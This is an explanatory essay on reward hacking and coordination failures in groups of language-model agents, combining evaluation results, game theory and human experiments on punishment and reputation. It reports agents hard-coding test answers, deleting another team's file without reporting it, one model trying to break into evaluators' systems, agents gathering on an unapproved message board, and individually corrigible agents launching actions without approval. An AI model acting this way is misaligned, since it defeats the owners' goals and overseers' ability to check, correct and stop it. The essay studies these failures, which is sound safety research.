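# Proxy gaming and coordination failures in groups of language-model agents

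## Agents, stand-in goals and social penalties

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned to produce text from a vast body of existing text. ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. An LLM agent is a language model that acts over many steps, with tools, memory and some independence. If a person asks why a program crashes, a chatbot gives an answer, while an agent opens the files, runs the program, reads the error, changes a line and runs it again. The agent may continue for hours without anyone approving each step.

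A multi-agent system consists of several LLM agents that affect one another through messages, shared files, markets or resources. Such a group can fall into proxy gaming, where it pursues a measurable stand-in for its goal and misses the goal itself. It can also suffer a coordination failure, where the agents get a worse result than they could have reached by coordinating their actions. Groups of people do both, though the prospect of a ruined reputation, punishment or expulsion restrains them somewhat. Researchers can now test directly how agents behave without those restraints and what happens when a designer adds them.

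In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) describe an agent as a model plus "software scaffolding", the ordinary code that connects the model to its tools, carries its messages and stores what it will need later. The scaffolding largely determines what an agent remembers, whom it can reach and what name it goes by. When Reid and colleagues write that an agent plans, they mean that its output would count as planning if a person had produced it, and they make no claim about its internal processes. "Cheat" and "collude" are best read the same way.

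Owners connect agents in different ways. A lead agent may split a job among subagents, which report back to it. Agents may instead work as equals on shared files, as programmers do on a shared codebase, so that each sees the others' work without exchanging messages. A message board lets any agent post to all the others. A shared record is a file or board where agents see one another's work and the verdict on it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, used one to study how cheating spreads from agent to agent.

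In a market, agents with different owners bargain, buy and sell, whereas the agents inside a company are under one organisation's control. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company's agent for processing new hires has to deal with the agents that open computer accounts and set up payroll. Their analysis covers only groups controlled by one organisation, and they warn that even such a group can be unsafe when each of its agents is safe.

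### What colleagues have and agents lack

The agents in a group may all run on the same model with different instructions, so they may vary less than human coworkers, who differ in schooling, temperament and blind spots. What fools one agent will probably fool the others, a failure that Reid and colleagues call monoculture collapse. A second opinion from the same model is therefore worth less than one from a coworker. Reid and colleagues also list conformity bias, in which agents confirm one another's errors when their owner was counting on independent checks.

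Memory differs too. An agent works from its instructions, the messages so far and the output of its tools. It loses that text when the task ends, unless the scaffolding saves some of it. An agent that cheats a partner on Monday can therefore meet the same partner on Tuesday without either of them remembering it.

A person has one body and, for most purposes, one name, but an agent's name is a label in software. Whoever runs the software can drop the name, give it to another agent or start fifty copies of the agent under separate names. A bad reputation does little harm to an agent that can return under a new name, and if each name gets a vote, the fifty copies get fifty votes.

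All this weakens social penalties, the losses that others impose on a rule-breaker. Reputation is information about an agent's past conduct that affects how others treat it later. It requires a memory to store the information and a lasting name to attach it to. Exclusion means removing an agent from the group or refusing to deal with it, and it fails if the agent can return as a newcomer. A punishment such as a fine works only if the agent has something to lose and the loss changes what it does next. People meet these conditions fairly well, which is one reason social penalties can work among them.

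Designers can supply much of what is missing, such as permanent identifiers, a log of past conduct and a procedure for removing agents. These mechanisms can introduce errors of their own, including false reports against agents that have broken no rule. The absence of penalties also doesn't by itself show that agents will behave badly. The models learned from human writing, which contains many examples of people keeping promises and condemning cheats, so an agent may follow a norm that nobody enforces. Experiments are needed to determine whether it does.

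### The stand-in and the goal

The group goal is the outcome that the group's owners (the people who set it up) want, such as working software. These outcomes are often slow or expensive to check, so owners score agents on a proxy objective, a measurable stand-in that the agents are meant to pursue instead of the goal. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) gives some familiar examples: user ratings stand in for helpful conversation, and passing unit tests (small automatic checks on a piece of code) stands in for working code.

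Suppose a team wants a program that gives the number of days in any month, and one of its tests wrongly expects 29 days in February 2100. A century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400, so February 2100 will have 28 days, and a correct program will fail the test. An agent working on the program can leave the code as it is, report the faulty test and accept the lower score. Or it can add a line that returns 29 for that month, which makes the program pass every test but give the wrong answer for February 2100.

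That added line is reward hacking, which means earning a good score through flaws in the grading without doing the intended work. It would also be cheating if the instructions had forbidden special answers written to suit a test. Some hacks go further and alter the grading itself. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a mathematical treatment of the gap between proxy and goal, classifies the rewriting of tests separately because the agent changes the environment people use to check its work.

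If a test is written so that correct code must fail it, any pass reveals a hack. In ordinary work most tests are sound, so a pass could mean either correct code or a hack. The testbed *Countdown-Code* gives the model an arithmetic puzzle and access to the code that grades it. To tell hacks from correct answers, it records separately whether the tests passed and whether the mathematics is right, and counts a hack when the two results differ. The same work found that when 1% of the worked examples in a model's training data contained hacks, the model learned to hack, and later reinforcement learning strengthened the habit. Rogero explains that training reinforces whatever raises the score, including successful hacks.

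Researchers do not all define cheating the same way. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on hacking exercises in simulated computer systems. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts as cheating any shortcut that the rules forbid or that falls outside the scope of the task, whether or not the model meant to deceive. Cheating rates are therefore hard to interpret without details of the test that produced them.

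### How often single agents cheat

The broadest current comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of tests that the AI safety company Gray Swan opened in December 2026. For each of 20 models, it gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, the scenarios span 11 simulated environments, Gray Swan ran each variant five times, and tampering with the scorer was only one of the behaviors counted as cheating. In one scenario, an agent assigned to free up space in a storage area shared by several teams deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

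| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

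The order of adjacent models in this table is uncertain. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, which nearly reaches the figures for GPT-6.2 Sol on one side and Gemini 4 Neon on the other. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large for that kind of error to explain. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, though it also sells private ones to AI developers.

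A model's developer and its capability are both poor guides to how often it cheats. Google's models, for example, differ widely. Every model that AISI tested attempted to cheat at least some of the time, with no clear trend as models grew stronger, and AISI suspects that the details of training matter more. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that in AISI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted to cheat in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. Among the other tests that Rogero collects, some show more hacking from stronger models and one shows less.

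The task matters as well. In AISI's most striking case, a set-up mistake made an exercise impossible to solve, much as the faulty calendar test makes an honest pass impossible. The model kept looking for a way round and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's own testing systems. Stating the rule does not always help. In a 2025 test by the research organisation METR, which Rogero reproduces, agents hacked in 80% of runs, whether or not the instructions included a request not to cheat. Newer models may well be more obedient, but that result is a reason not to rely on a written rule alone to restrain them.

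A low cheating rate for single agents is less reassuring in a group. Suppose that each of 100 agents cheats with a probability of 0.8%, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them cheats is 1 − 0.992^100, or about 55%. If each agent's probability is 4.1%, the chance is above 98%. Copies of one model are unlikely to be independent, so cheating would probably be concentrated in a few groups and absent from many others. How much a single cheat matters depends on what the other agents do when they see it, which testing one agent at a time cannot measure.

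### Miscoordination, free-riding, conflict and collusion

People tend to say that a group "failed to cooperate" to describe quite different things. One is miscoordination, where everyone wants the same thing and nobody breaks a rule, but their actions don't fit together. For example, two friends agree to meet at the station and wait for an hour at different entrances. Two agents also miscoordinate when they each rewrite the same file and wipe out the other's changes.

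Free-riding is taking a share of what the group produces without contributing. Suppose four flatmates share a kitchen. An hour of cleaning takes 1 point of effort and gives each of the four, including the cleaner, half a point of comfort. If all four clean, each ends up with 4 × 0.5 − 1 = 1 point. A flatmate who stops while the others carry on gets 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. If everyone stops, everyone gets nothing. Whatever the others do, stopping saves 1 point and loses only half a point, so each is tempted to stop and all can end up worse off. A situation in which each gains by acting selfishly but all lose if all do so is called a social dilemma. It can arise even among agents with a single owner. Reid and colleagues describe "mixed motive dynamics", in which each agent sensibly pursues its own objective and the group suffers. An owner can cause this just by scoring every agent on its own output.

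In open conflict, the parties work against each other and end up worse off. For example, two neighbours go to court over a hedge and spend more on lawyers than either garden is worth. Both would be richer if they settled, but they fail to reach an agreement. Better information would not help much, because each already understands what the other is doing.

Collusion is coordination by some agents that benefits them at the expense of the group goal or of outsiders. For example, the only two roofing firms in a town might take turns submitting the low bid, so that every householder overpays. Because the firms share information, keep their promises and trust each other, they would score highly on a measure of cooperation that ignored the harm to householders.

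A remedy for one of these problems can do nothing for another, or make it worse. Better communication would have let the friends meet, but it would also help the roofers fix their prices. A penalty for idleness might get the kitchen cleaned, but the friends at the station had done nothing to deserve one. Reputation can even hold a cartel together, since a roofer who breaks the deal loses the other's trust. So it matters who imposes a penalty and which rule it enforces.

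### Where the evidence comes from

Theory can show exactly when pursuing a measure must damage the goal, or when the threat of punishment is enough to make selfish players cooperate. These results hold when the theory's assumptions do, but a given language model may not meet them. Experiments with people have tested penalties under controlled conditions, with real money at stake. Unlike some agents, though, human subjects remember the previous round and cannot copy themselves, so the findings are more useful for deciding what to try with agents than for predicting what agents will do.

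Experiments with agents are easy to repeat and allow very fine control. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Some varied only the label that marked a teammate's cheat as accepted or rejected, so any difference in behaviour must come from that label. However, the tasks are artificial, and newer models replace the ones tested within months. Real incidents aren't artificial, but they lack experimental control. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concerns roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation but found one another on an unapproved message board. No researcher scripted their behaviour, but there is also no otherwise identical group without the message board to compare them with.

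## Theory: how a group that works to a measure misses its goal

Suppose an owner gives four agents equal shares of their team's score. Each agent can work honestly, cheat or idle. Honest work takes 3 points of effort and adds 8 points to both the score and the true value of the result. Cheating takes 1 point of effort and adds 8 points to the score only. Idling takes no effort and adds nothing.

Each agent gets 2 points for every 8 points on the score. An agent that works honestly gives up 3 points to get 2 back, so it loses 1, while an agent that cheats gives up 1 to get the same 2, so it gains 1. This is true whatever the other three do. If each agent cares only about its own points, all four cheat, the score reaches 32 and the true value is 0.

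Four honest workers would also have scored 32, so the owner can't tell the two teams apart by score. Each agent ends up with 8 − 1 = 7 points, more than the 8 − 3 = 5 it would have had if all four had worked honestly, so the owner bears the whole loss.

### When a proxy is safe to pursue

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when pursuing a proxy could make the true result worse. In their terms, a policy is a complete rule for how an agent behaves. J₁(π) is the true reward that policy π earns on average, and J₂(π) is its average proxy reward. The proxy is hackable if the agent has two policies available, π and π′, such that

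J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In words, switching from π′ to π raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable.

In one example, a robot cleans a house with three rooms, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because no change in which rooms the robot cleans can raise the proxy while lowering the true reward. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because the robot scores 1 for cleaning the attic alone and 0 for cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would prefer the two clean rooms.

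Harmless omissions of this kind are rare. Skalse and colleagues proved that if the agent can use any policy, including ones that choose at random, an unhackable proxy must rank all policies exactly as the true reward does, unless one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. This still holds if the agent is limited to policies that score close to the maximum. But if it is limited to a finite list of policies, some useful unhackable proxy always exists.

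The opening example shows how random choice can make a proxy hackable. A single agent adds 8 to both totals by honest work, 8 to the score alone by cheating, and nothing by idling. No switch among these three raises the score and lowers the true value, since going from honest work to cheating leaves the score unchanged. But if the agent can also toss a coin between honest work and idling, which adds 4 to both totals on average, then switching from the coin toss to cheating raises the average score from 4 to 8 and cuts the average true value from 4 to 0.

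Skalse and colleagues consider one agent, but their definition also applies to the joint policy of a team. Adding a second agent has the same effect as the coin. If one agent works honestly and the other idles, the team's score and true value are both 8. If both cheat, the score rises to 16 and the true value falls to 0. So a proxy can be unhackable for one agent and hackable for two, even though each has the same three choices as before.

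A hackable proxy need not lead to hacking, because the agent may never find the harmful policy. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts a proxy as hackable even if the only problem is an obscure policy with a low score and a high true reward, such as a dishwashing robot that solves climate change. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a narrower definition for proxies that normally track the true reward. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates it, such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than some reference policy. If the four agents produced a true value of 16 before the owner began to score them, a fall to 0 would count as hacking, but a rise to 20 would not, even though 32 was possible.

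### Four ways a measure fails

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. People now apply "Goodhart's law" to almost any target that backfires. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind such failures.

Regressional Goodhart comes from error in the measure. If the measure M equals the goal G plus random noise, picking the option with the highest M favors options with high noise as well as high G. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. If ability and error are independent and follow bell curves with the same spread, a player who measures 10 points above average is, on average, only 5 points above average in ability, so choosing by the measure still beats choosing at random.

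In extremal Goodhart, pursuing a measure leads to conditions where it no longer tracks the goal as it did before. For example, a wind gauge may be accurate in ordinary weather but read too low in a storm that exceeds its design limits.

Causal Goodhart occurs when someone acts on a feature that correlates with the goal but doesn't cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) explains that an automatic grader may learn to reward length because informative answers tend to be long. A model can then raise its grade by padding its answers.

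Adversarial Goodhart occurs when someone with other aims responds to the measure. In a possibly untrue story about colonial India, the British authorities paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. Similarly, the cheats in the four-agent team find an easier way to produce the score that the owner rewards.

The harm from pursuing a measure depends on the gap between the measure and the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak law, where pursuing the measure further becomes useless, from a strong law, where it does damage. They prove that which law applies depends on how common very large gaps are. An owner who has seen only small gaps may therefore have little idea what harder optimisation will do.

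Social penalties can deter cobra breeders. They do nothing about a faulty wind gauge, where nobody has broken a rule.

### Failures that need several agents

*Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) extends this analysis to several agents that each pursue a measure with incomplete knowledge of the others, and describes five failures.

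He calls one of them accidental steering. In one of his models, the result improves with the sum of everyone's actions up to a threshold and gets worse beyond it, while each agent sees only its own action. Suppose four fleets fish the same stock, which collapses if the total catch exceeds 20 tonnes. At 5 tonnes each, the stock survives. If each fleet adds one tonne, the total is 24 and the stock collapses.

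Manheim uses "coordination failure" more narrowly than usual, to mean that agents get in each other's way even though their goals are compatible. His example is research funding. Suppose two teams have 10 units of effort each, and a grant is divided in proportion to the effort they spend on applying. Each team gets half whether both spend 1 unit or both spend 5, but spending 5 leaves each team 5 units for research instead of 9.

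The remaining three failures involve an opponent that exploits a victim:

- In adversarial optimisation, the opponent seeks out situations that the victim misjudges, as when a chess program chooses openings that its rival plays badly.
- In input spoofing and filtering, the opponent supplies false evidence or hides true evidence. A seller might post fake reviews, or discourage unhappy customers from posting real ones.
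- In goal co-option, the opponent gains control of a system the victim relies on and might, for instance, change the labels in its training data.

Manheim argues that such failures are unavoidable in complex systems, because every agent has to work with a simplified picture of the others. His argument shows that these failures can happen, but not how often. He wrote in 2018 that the cases seen so far had done little damage. In one, two simple pricing programs on Amazon reacted to each other until a biology book cost tens of millions of dollars.

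The same cause can produce different kinds of failure. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out that when some agents know things that others don't, this can lead to miscoordination if they share a goal, or to conflict if their goals differ. Telling each fleet the total catch might therefore prevent overfishing, unless each fleet would rather let the others cut back.

### Free-riding on a shared score

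If the owner of the four agents makes cheating impossible, each agent still loses 1 point by working honestly. All four therefore idle, although each would have 5 points if everyone worked. This is the same social dilemma as the flatmates' dirty kitchen.

Dividing the score differently doesn't solve the problem. Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, studied teams whose members share what they produce, and Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, sets out the central proof. In the model, each member cares only about pay and effort, and nobody can observe anyone else's effort, so pay can depend only on the team's total output. If the members divide exactly what they produce, no formula for dividing it can make the most efficient level of effort stable, because someone will always gain by doing less.

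In the four-agent team, one idler lowers the total from 32 to 24. Nobody knows who idled, so to deter each agent, the formula must cut every agent's pay by at least the 3 points that idling saves. Those cuts add up to at least 12 points, but there are only 8 fewer points to distribute. Border's proof relies on the same shortfall. It assumes that agents can vary their effort by small amounts, and under that assumption the shortfall always appears. If agents could only work fully or not at all, equal shares would deter idling as long as idling saved less than 2 points.

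The remedy is to let the owner keep some of the output. Suppose each agent gets 4 points if the total reaches 32 and nothing otherwise. An agent that idles while the others work now saves 3 points of effort but loses 4 points of reward, so it is stable for everyone to work honestly. Holmstrom concluded that firms with a separate owner have an advantage over partnerships that divide all their output among the workers.

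The scheme still has two weaknesses. One agent can't reach the target alone, so all four idling is also stable. And if cheating becomes possible again, the agents can reach the target by giving up 1 each instead of 3.

The scheme also punishes three agents who worked hard when a fourth idles. *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) analyses a harsher version for risk-averse agents, a "massacre" contract that punishes all but one of them when the result is poor. It can secure efficient effort in more situations than any other contract that pays out exactly what the team produces. Collective punishment can therefore work in theory, if the owner accepts that innocent agents will be punished.

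### What a penalty changes

An owner who can identify individual cheats can be more precise and fine only them. The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught. If the owner catches one cheat in four, the fine has to exceed 4 points for the expected penalty to exceed 1. This table gives each agent's net gain with and without an expected penalty of 1.5, and with an added bonus of 1.5 that only honest workers receive.

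| Choice | No penalty | Penalty for cheating | Penalty and bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | −1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Cheating | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Idling | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The penalty stops the cheating, but the agents switch to idling, which is still better for them than honest work. The score drops from 32 to 0, while the true value stays at 0. An owner who watched only the score would wrongly conclude that the penalty had made a productive team unproductive.

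Agents will work honestly only if a further incentive is worth more than 1 point to each of them. False reports raise the amount needed. If an honest worker expects to lose 0.5 points to mistaken accusations, the bonus of 1.5 leaves it with 0, the same as an idler. Even without an incentive from the owner, agents that expect to meet again may work honestly to keep one another's future cooperation.

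A bonus also requires some way of recognising honest work, but most measures cover only part of a job. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies agents with several tasks. Suppose an agent has ten hours to divide between fixing bugs, which the owner counts, and writing documentation, which the owner doesn't. If an hour of one is as tiring as an hour of the other, each hour of documentation means giving up a payment for fixing bugs, so even an agent that never cheats will spend all ten hours on bugs.

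The model explains why an employer might pay a fixed wage even when good measures of output exist and workers respond strongly to incentives. Under a fixed wage, a worker loses no pay by spending time on the documentation. A fixed wage works only if the worker will do a reasonable amount without being paid by results. Another remedy is to split the job, so that one agent fixes bugs for a bonus and another, whose reward does not depend on the bug count, writes the documentation.

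### Safe agents in an unsafe group

Safety often doesn't compose, meaning that a group can lack a safety property that each of its members has. An owner therefore can't rely on testing every agent and admitting only safe ones as a way to avoid these calculations. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) describes a real case in which a hacking group used Claude to split a spying campaign into tasks that looked harmless, then had other Claude agents carry them out. Safeguards that checked each task separately missed the harm of the whole campaign.

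In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) proved a result of this kind for corrigibility, an agent's willingness to let people oversee it and shut it down. They built on a model with a single agent that can act immediately, wait for a person's approval or switch itself off. The agent is unsure how much good or harm the action would do. The person knows, but sometimes makes mistakes. Waiting is useful because the person will usually block a harmful action. An agent that prefers to wait counts as corrigible.

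Suppose the agent's belief about the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and β measures how erratic the person is. The agent is then willing to wait only if μ lies between −σ²/(2β) and σ²/(2β). With σ and β both equal to 1, the limits are −0.5 and 0.5. The range is narrower for an agent that is more certain of the action's value or trusts the person less.

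Now suppose two agents under one manager each control an advertising campaign. Each expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 and the other's to lose 0.48. If both campaigns run, the firm splits its budget 40 to 60 between them. When the other campaign is off, each agent expects 0.49 from waiting and 0.48 from launching, so both are individually corrigible.

When both agents are choosing, the only stable pair of choices is for both to launch without approval. If agent 2 launches, agent 1 expects −0.10 from launching too and −0.18 from waiting, because a manager who is free to choose might run only agent 2's campaign. If agent 1 launches, agent 2 expects 0.10 from launching and 0.03 from waiting. Yet by their own estimates, agent 1 would get 0.39 and agent 2 would get 0.40 if both waited.

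A mutual promise to wait would not hold, because agent 1 expects 0.41 from launching while agent 2 waits. In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues give a more hopeful example, in which two countries' agents face a cyber threat. Each side gets 6 points if both wait and 3 if both act, and an agent that acts while the other waits gets 4. Each agent does better by waiting if it expects the other to wait, so better communication might be enough to keep both waiting.

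Corrigible agents remain corrigible as a group, however many there are, if the value of their actions together is exactly the sum of the actions' separate values. Even a small departure from that sum can break this result. Suppose an agent expects 0.4 from its own action, and that action and another agent's are together worth 0.15 more than their sum. On its own, the first agent waits because 0.4 is within the limit of 0.5. If the other agent acts, the first agent's action is worth 0.55, so it no longer waits.

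The advertising agents start very close to the limit, with a difference of only 0.01 between waiting and launching. The model also has fixed beliefs, simultaneous choices and no communication. It proves that testing agents one at a time can't guarantee a corrigible group, but it can't predict how often real groups will fail. In *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025) had earlier worked out what an agent in a game against an adversary must believe about the game and about human rationality in order to ask for supervision. Changing those beliefs may be one way to restore corrigibility.

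### Where language models may not fit

The models of teamwork assume that agents are self-interested and dislike effort. A language model earns no wage, and it isn't clear that it dislikes effort. Training may still make it behave like such an agent. Anderson warns that rewarding agents for their apparent contribution to a group would encourage free-riding and false claims of credit. Training them to serve as subagents may instead make them too willing to follow other agents. Two teams with the same payoffs could therefore behave quite differently, depending on how their agents were trained.

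The assumption that agents have stable preferences is also doubtful. Anderson argues that an agent's goals can depend on its context and that the goals of many copies of a model may shift together. A penalty that deters an agent from cheating when it works alone may not deter it once it has seen a teammate cheat successfully.

Agents also have to know which actions are rewarded. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) had four models from 2025 play simple grid games without explaining the rewards. One game punishes a dangerous shortcut only when a supervisor is present. A well-informed selfish agent would take the shortcut only when unsupervised, but all four models preferred it whether or not the supervisor was there. GPT-5-mini averaged 28.09 on the visible reward and 13.39 on a hidden one that measured safety. These models are now old, but the result illustrates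 the general point that a penalty can't deter an agent that doesn't know about it.

Good behaviour can be equally misleading. In another game, a Qwen model scored well for not resisting interruption, but its written reasoning showed that it had walked onto the interruption square because it mistook the square for an object to collect.

Finally, copies of one model may not choose independently. Suppose each of the four agents assumes that the other three will do whatever it does, though models may not reason like this. Honest work would then bring each agent 5 points, cheating 7 and idling 0. Agents would no longer have a reason to idle, but cheating would still bring 2 points more than honest work. An expected penalty of more than 2 points would therefore be enough to make honest work the best choice, without any bonus.

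## What reputation, punishment and exclusion do in human groups

The four-agent team needed an owner to set its fines and bonuses. People often restrain one another without one, by refusing to deal with cheats, punishing them or excluding them from the group. Game theorists have worked out when such penalties can make even selfish people cooperate, and experimenters have tested them on students with real money at stake.

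### Conditions for cooperation

The usual starting point is the prisoner's dilemma, a social dilemma in which two players each either cooperate or defect. In the version in *Discounted Repeated Games*, course slides by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player gets more points by defecting, whatever the other does, so two selfish players who meet only once will both defect.

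If they expect to meet again, each can make future cooperation depend on what the other does now. Under a strategy known as grim trigger, a player cooperates until someone defects, and then defects forever. Let δ be the weight that a player puts on the next round compared with this one. It can also stand for the chance that there will be a next round. With T = 5 for defecting against a cooperator, R = 3 for mutual cooperation and P = 1 for mutual defection, the two choices are worth:

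- Cooperating in every round: R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ)
- Defecting now and facing defection ever after: T + δP/(1 − δ)

Cooperating is at least as good when

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2.

If the chance of another round is 50%, cooperating and defecting are both worth 6 points. At 60%, cooperating is worth 7.5 and defecting 6.5. At 40%, cooperating is worth 5 and defecting about 5.7. The calculation is the same when the players are cooperating to fix prices.

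Meeting this condition makes cooperation possible but not certain, since defection by both players in every round is also stable. If selfish players know which round is the last, cooperation breaks down. Nobody has a reason to cooperate in the last round, so nobody has anything to lose by defecting in the round before it, and so on back to the start.

People often deal with others they may never meet again. In indirect reciprocity, a person who helps someone today gets help later from others who know about it. The biologists Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund showed that this works only if the probability of knowing a partner's record, q, exceeds c/b, where c is the cost of helping and b is its benefit.

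Suppose that people help everyone except those they know to be selfish, and that they know a partner's record with probability q. Someone who helps loses c and gains b. Someone who never helps loses nothing and still gains b from any partner who doesn't know their record, or (1 − q)b on average. Helping is better if b − c > (1 − q)b, which simplifies to q > c/b. If the helper gives up 2 points and the recipient gains 5, people must know their partners' records more than 40% of the time for helping to be better.

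What the record contains also matters. A person who refuses to help a known cheat has a refusal on record, which may look like selfishness to anyone who doesn't know the reason. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022), a survey of this research, explains that cooperation can depend on whether people see only a partner's past actions or also their context.

Community enforcement, in which strangers punish on behalf of others, can in principle work without records. Deb and González-Díaz (2019) describe the version that the economists Michihiro Kandori and Glenn Ellison studied, where players see only their own dealings and can't identify their partners. Anyone who meets a defector defects against every later partner. In a group of eight that pairs off at random each round, one cheat can lead to two defectors after one round, four after two and all eight after three, which leaves the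 cheat with nobody to exploit.

That threat can keep selfish players honest, but most of the punishment falls on people who did nothing wrong, and one player who never cooperates can ruin the arrangement for everyone. Wolitzky argues that in more realistic models, a community has to aim its penalties at individuals, which takes a lot of information and communication. Kandori also proved, in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992), that a community that penalises individuals can achieve any mutually beneficial outcome if each member carries a label, such as a reputation, a membership or a licence, and the community updates the labels systematically.

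Seller ratings on eBay are labels of this kind. A cheated buyer can do little to a distant seller, but one bad rating may put off many later buyers. Buyers who leave ratings may also need protection. Wolitzky describes evidence that eBay sellers retaliated against buyers who rated them badly in 2006 and 2007. In 2008, eBay changed the system so that only sellers received ratings.

### What the experiments found

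In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (2000) tested whether people would pay to punish free-riders. They divided 112 students in Zurich into groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens per round. Students could keep their tokens or put them into a project that paid every member 0.4 tokens for each token in it. Contributing a token therefore cost a student 0.6 tokens, but if all four contributed everything, each ended up with 32 tokens instead of 20.

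Every student played ten rounds with punishment and ten without. In the rounds with punishment, students saw what each member of their group had contributed and could assign punishment points. Each point removed a tenth of the target's earnings for that round. One point cost the punisher 1 token, and ten points against the same person cost 30. Some students stayed with the same partners, while the rest joined a new random group each round. The computer shuffled the order in which contributions appeared, so even partners couldn't track one another's contributions from round to round. The table shows average contributions out of 20.

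| Groups | All rounds, no punishment | All rounds, with punishment | Last round, no punishment | Last round, with punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Partners | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |

Selfish players would never punish, because punishing costs them money and brings them nothing in the last round or among strangers. Expecting no punishment, they would contribute nothing whether or not it was allowed. The students did punish, and they punished a member more the further that member's contribution fell below the others' average. Contributions jumped as soon as punishment became possible, which suggests that the threat alone had some effect. Partners who were punished for holding back tokens contributed more in the next round in 89% of cases, by an average of 4.6 tokens.

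Groups of partners earned less with punishment than without it until the fourth round, and strangers earned less until the last two rounds. By the final round, punishment had raised earnings by about 20% among partners and 10% among strangers. A group that lasts only three rounds might therefore be better off without punishment.

Reputation can be a cheaper penalty. Milinski, Semmann and Krambeck (2002), in *Reputation helps solve the 'tragedy of the commons'*, had 114 students play two games in groups of six under fixed pseudonyms. In the pool game, students could contribute 2.50 German marks each, and the experimenters doubled the total and divided it equally among all six, so a contributor got back only 0.83 marks of each 2.50. In the helping game, a student could pay 2.50 marks to give another student 4 marks, after seeing how that student had behaved in both games. By Nowak and Sigmund's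 rule, helping requires people to know more than 2.5/4, or 62.5%, of the records, and here everyone could see all of them.

Contributions declined in groups that played eight rounds of the pool game in a row, but held up in groups that alternated between the games. Students tended to refuse help to anyone who had just kept their money out of the pool. Refusing saved a student 2.50 marks, whereas Fehr and Gächter's participants had to pay to punish someone.

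All the groups then finished with four rounds of the pool game. Milinski and colleagues told about half of them that there would be no more helping rounds. Contributions fell in those groups and held steady in the others. Both sets still had their names and records, so the difference must come from whether a good reputation would be useful later.

Expulsion was even more effective. In *Cooperation under the threat of expulsion in a public goods experiment*, Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman (2005) put 128 students into groups of 16 for games of 15 rounds. Each student received 10 experimental dollars per round, and each dollar contributed paid 0.20 to every member. In some games, the students could vote to expel members after each round except the last. If at least half of the group voted against someone, that person moved permanently to a second group, where everyone received only 5 dollars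 per round. Each vote that led to an expulsion cost the voter about one real cent.

Without expulsion, average contributions fell from 67% of the students' money in the first round to 8% in the last. When the same students then played with expulsion, they started at 83% and reached almost 98% by the twelfth round. Students who played two games with expulsion contributed everything in rounds 10 to 13 of their second game. They also expelled fewer people in the second game, an average of 1.25 out of 16, down from 2.25 in the first. Contributions were higher with expulsion even when the averages included the expelled students.

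Everyone the voters expelled was among the lowest contributors. Cooperation depended heavily on the threat of expulsion. In a 2004 working paper of the same title, the three economists reported that contributions dropped exceptionally sharply in the last round, when expulsion was no longer possible.

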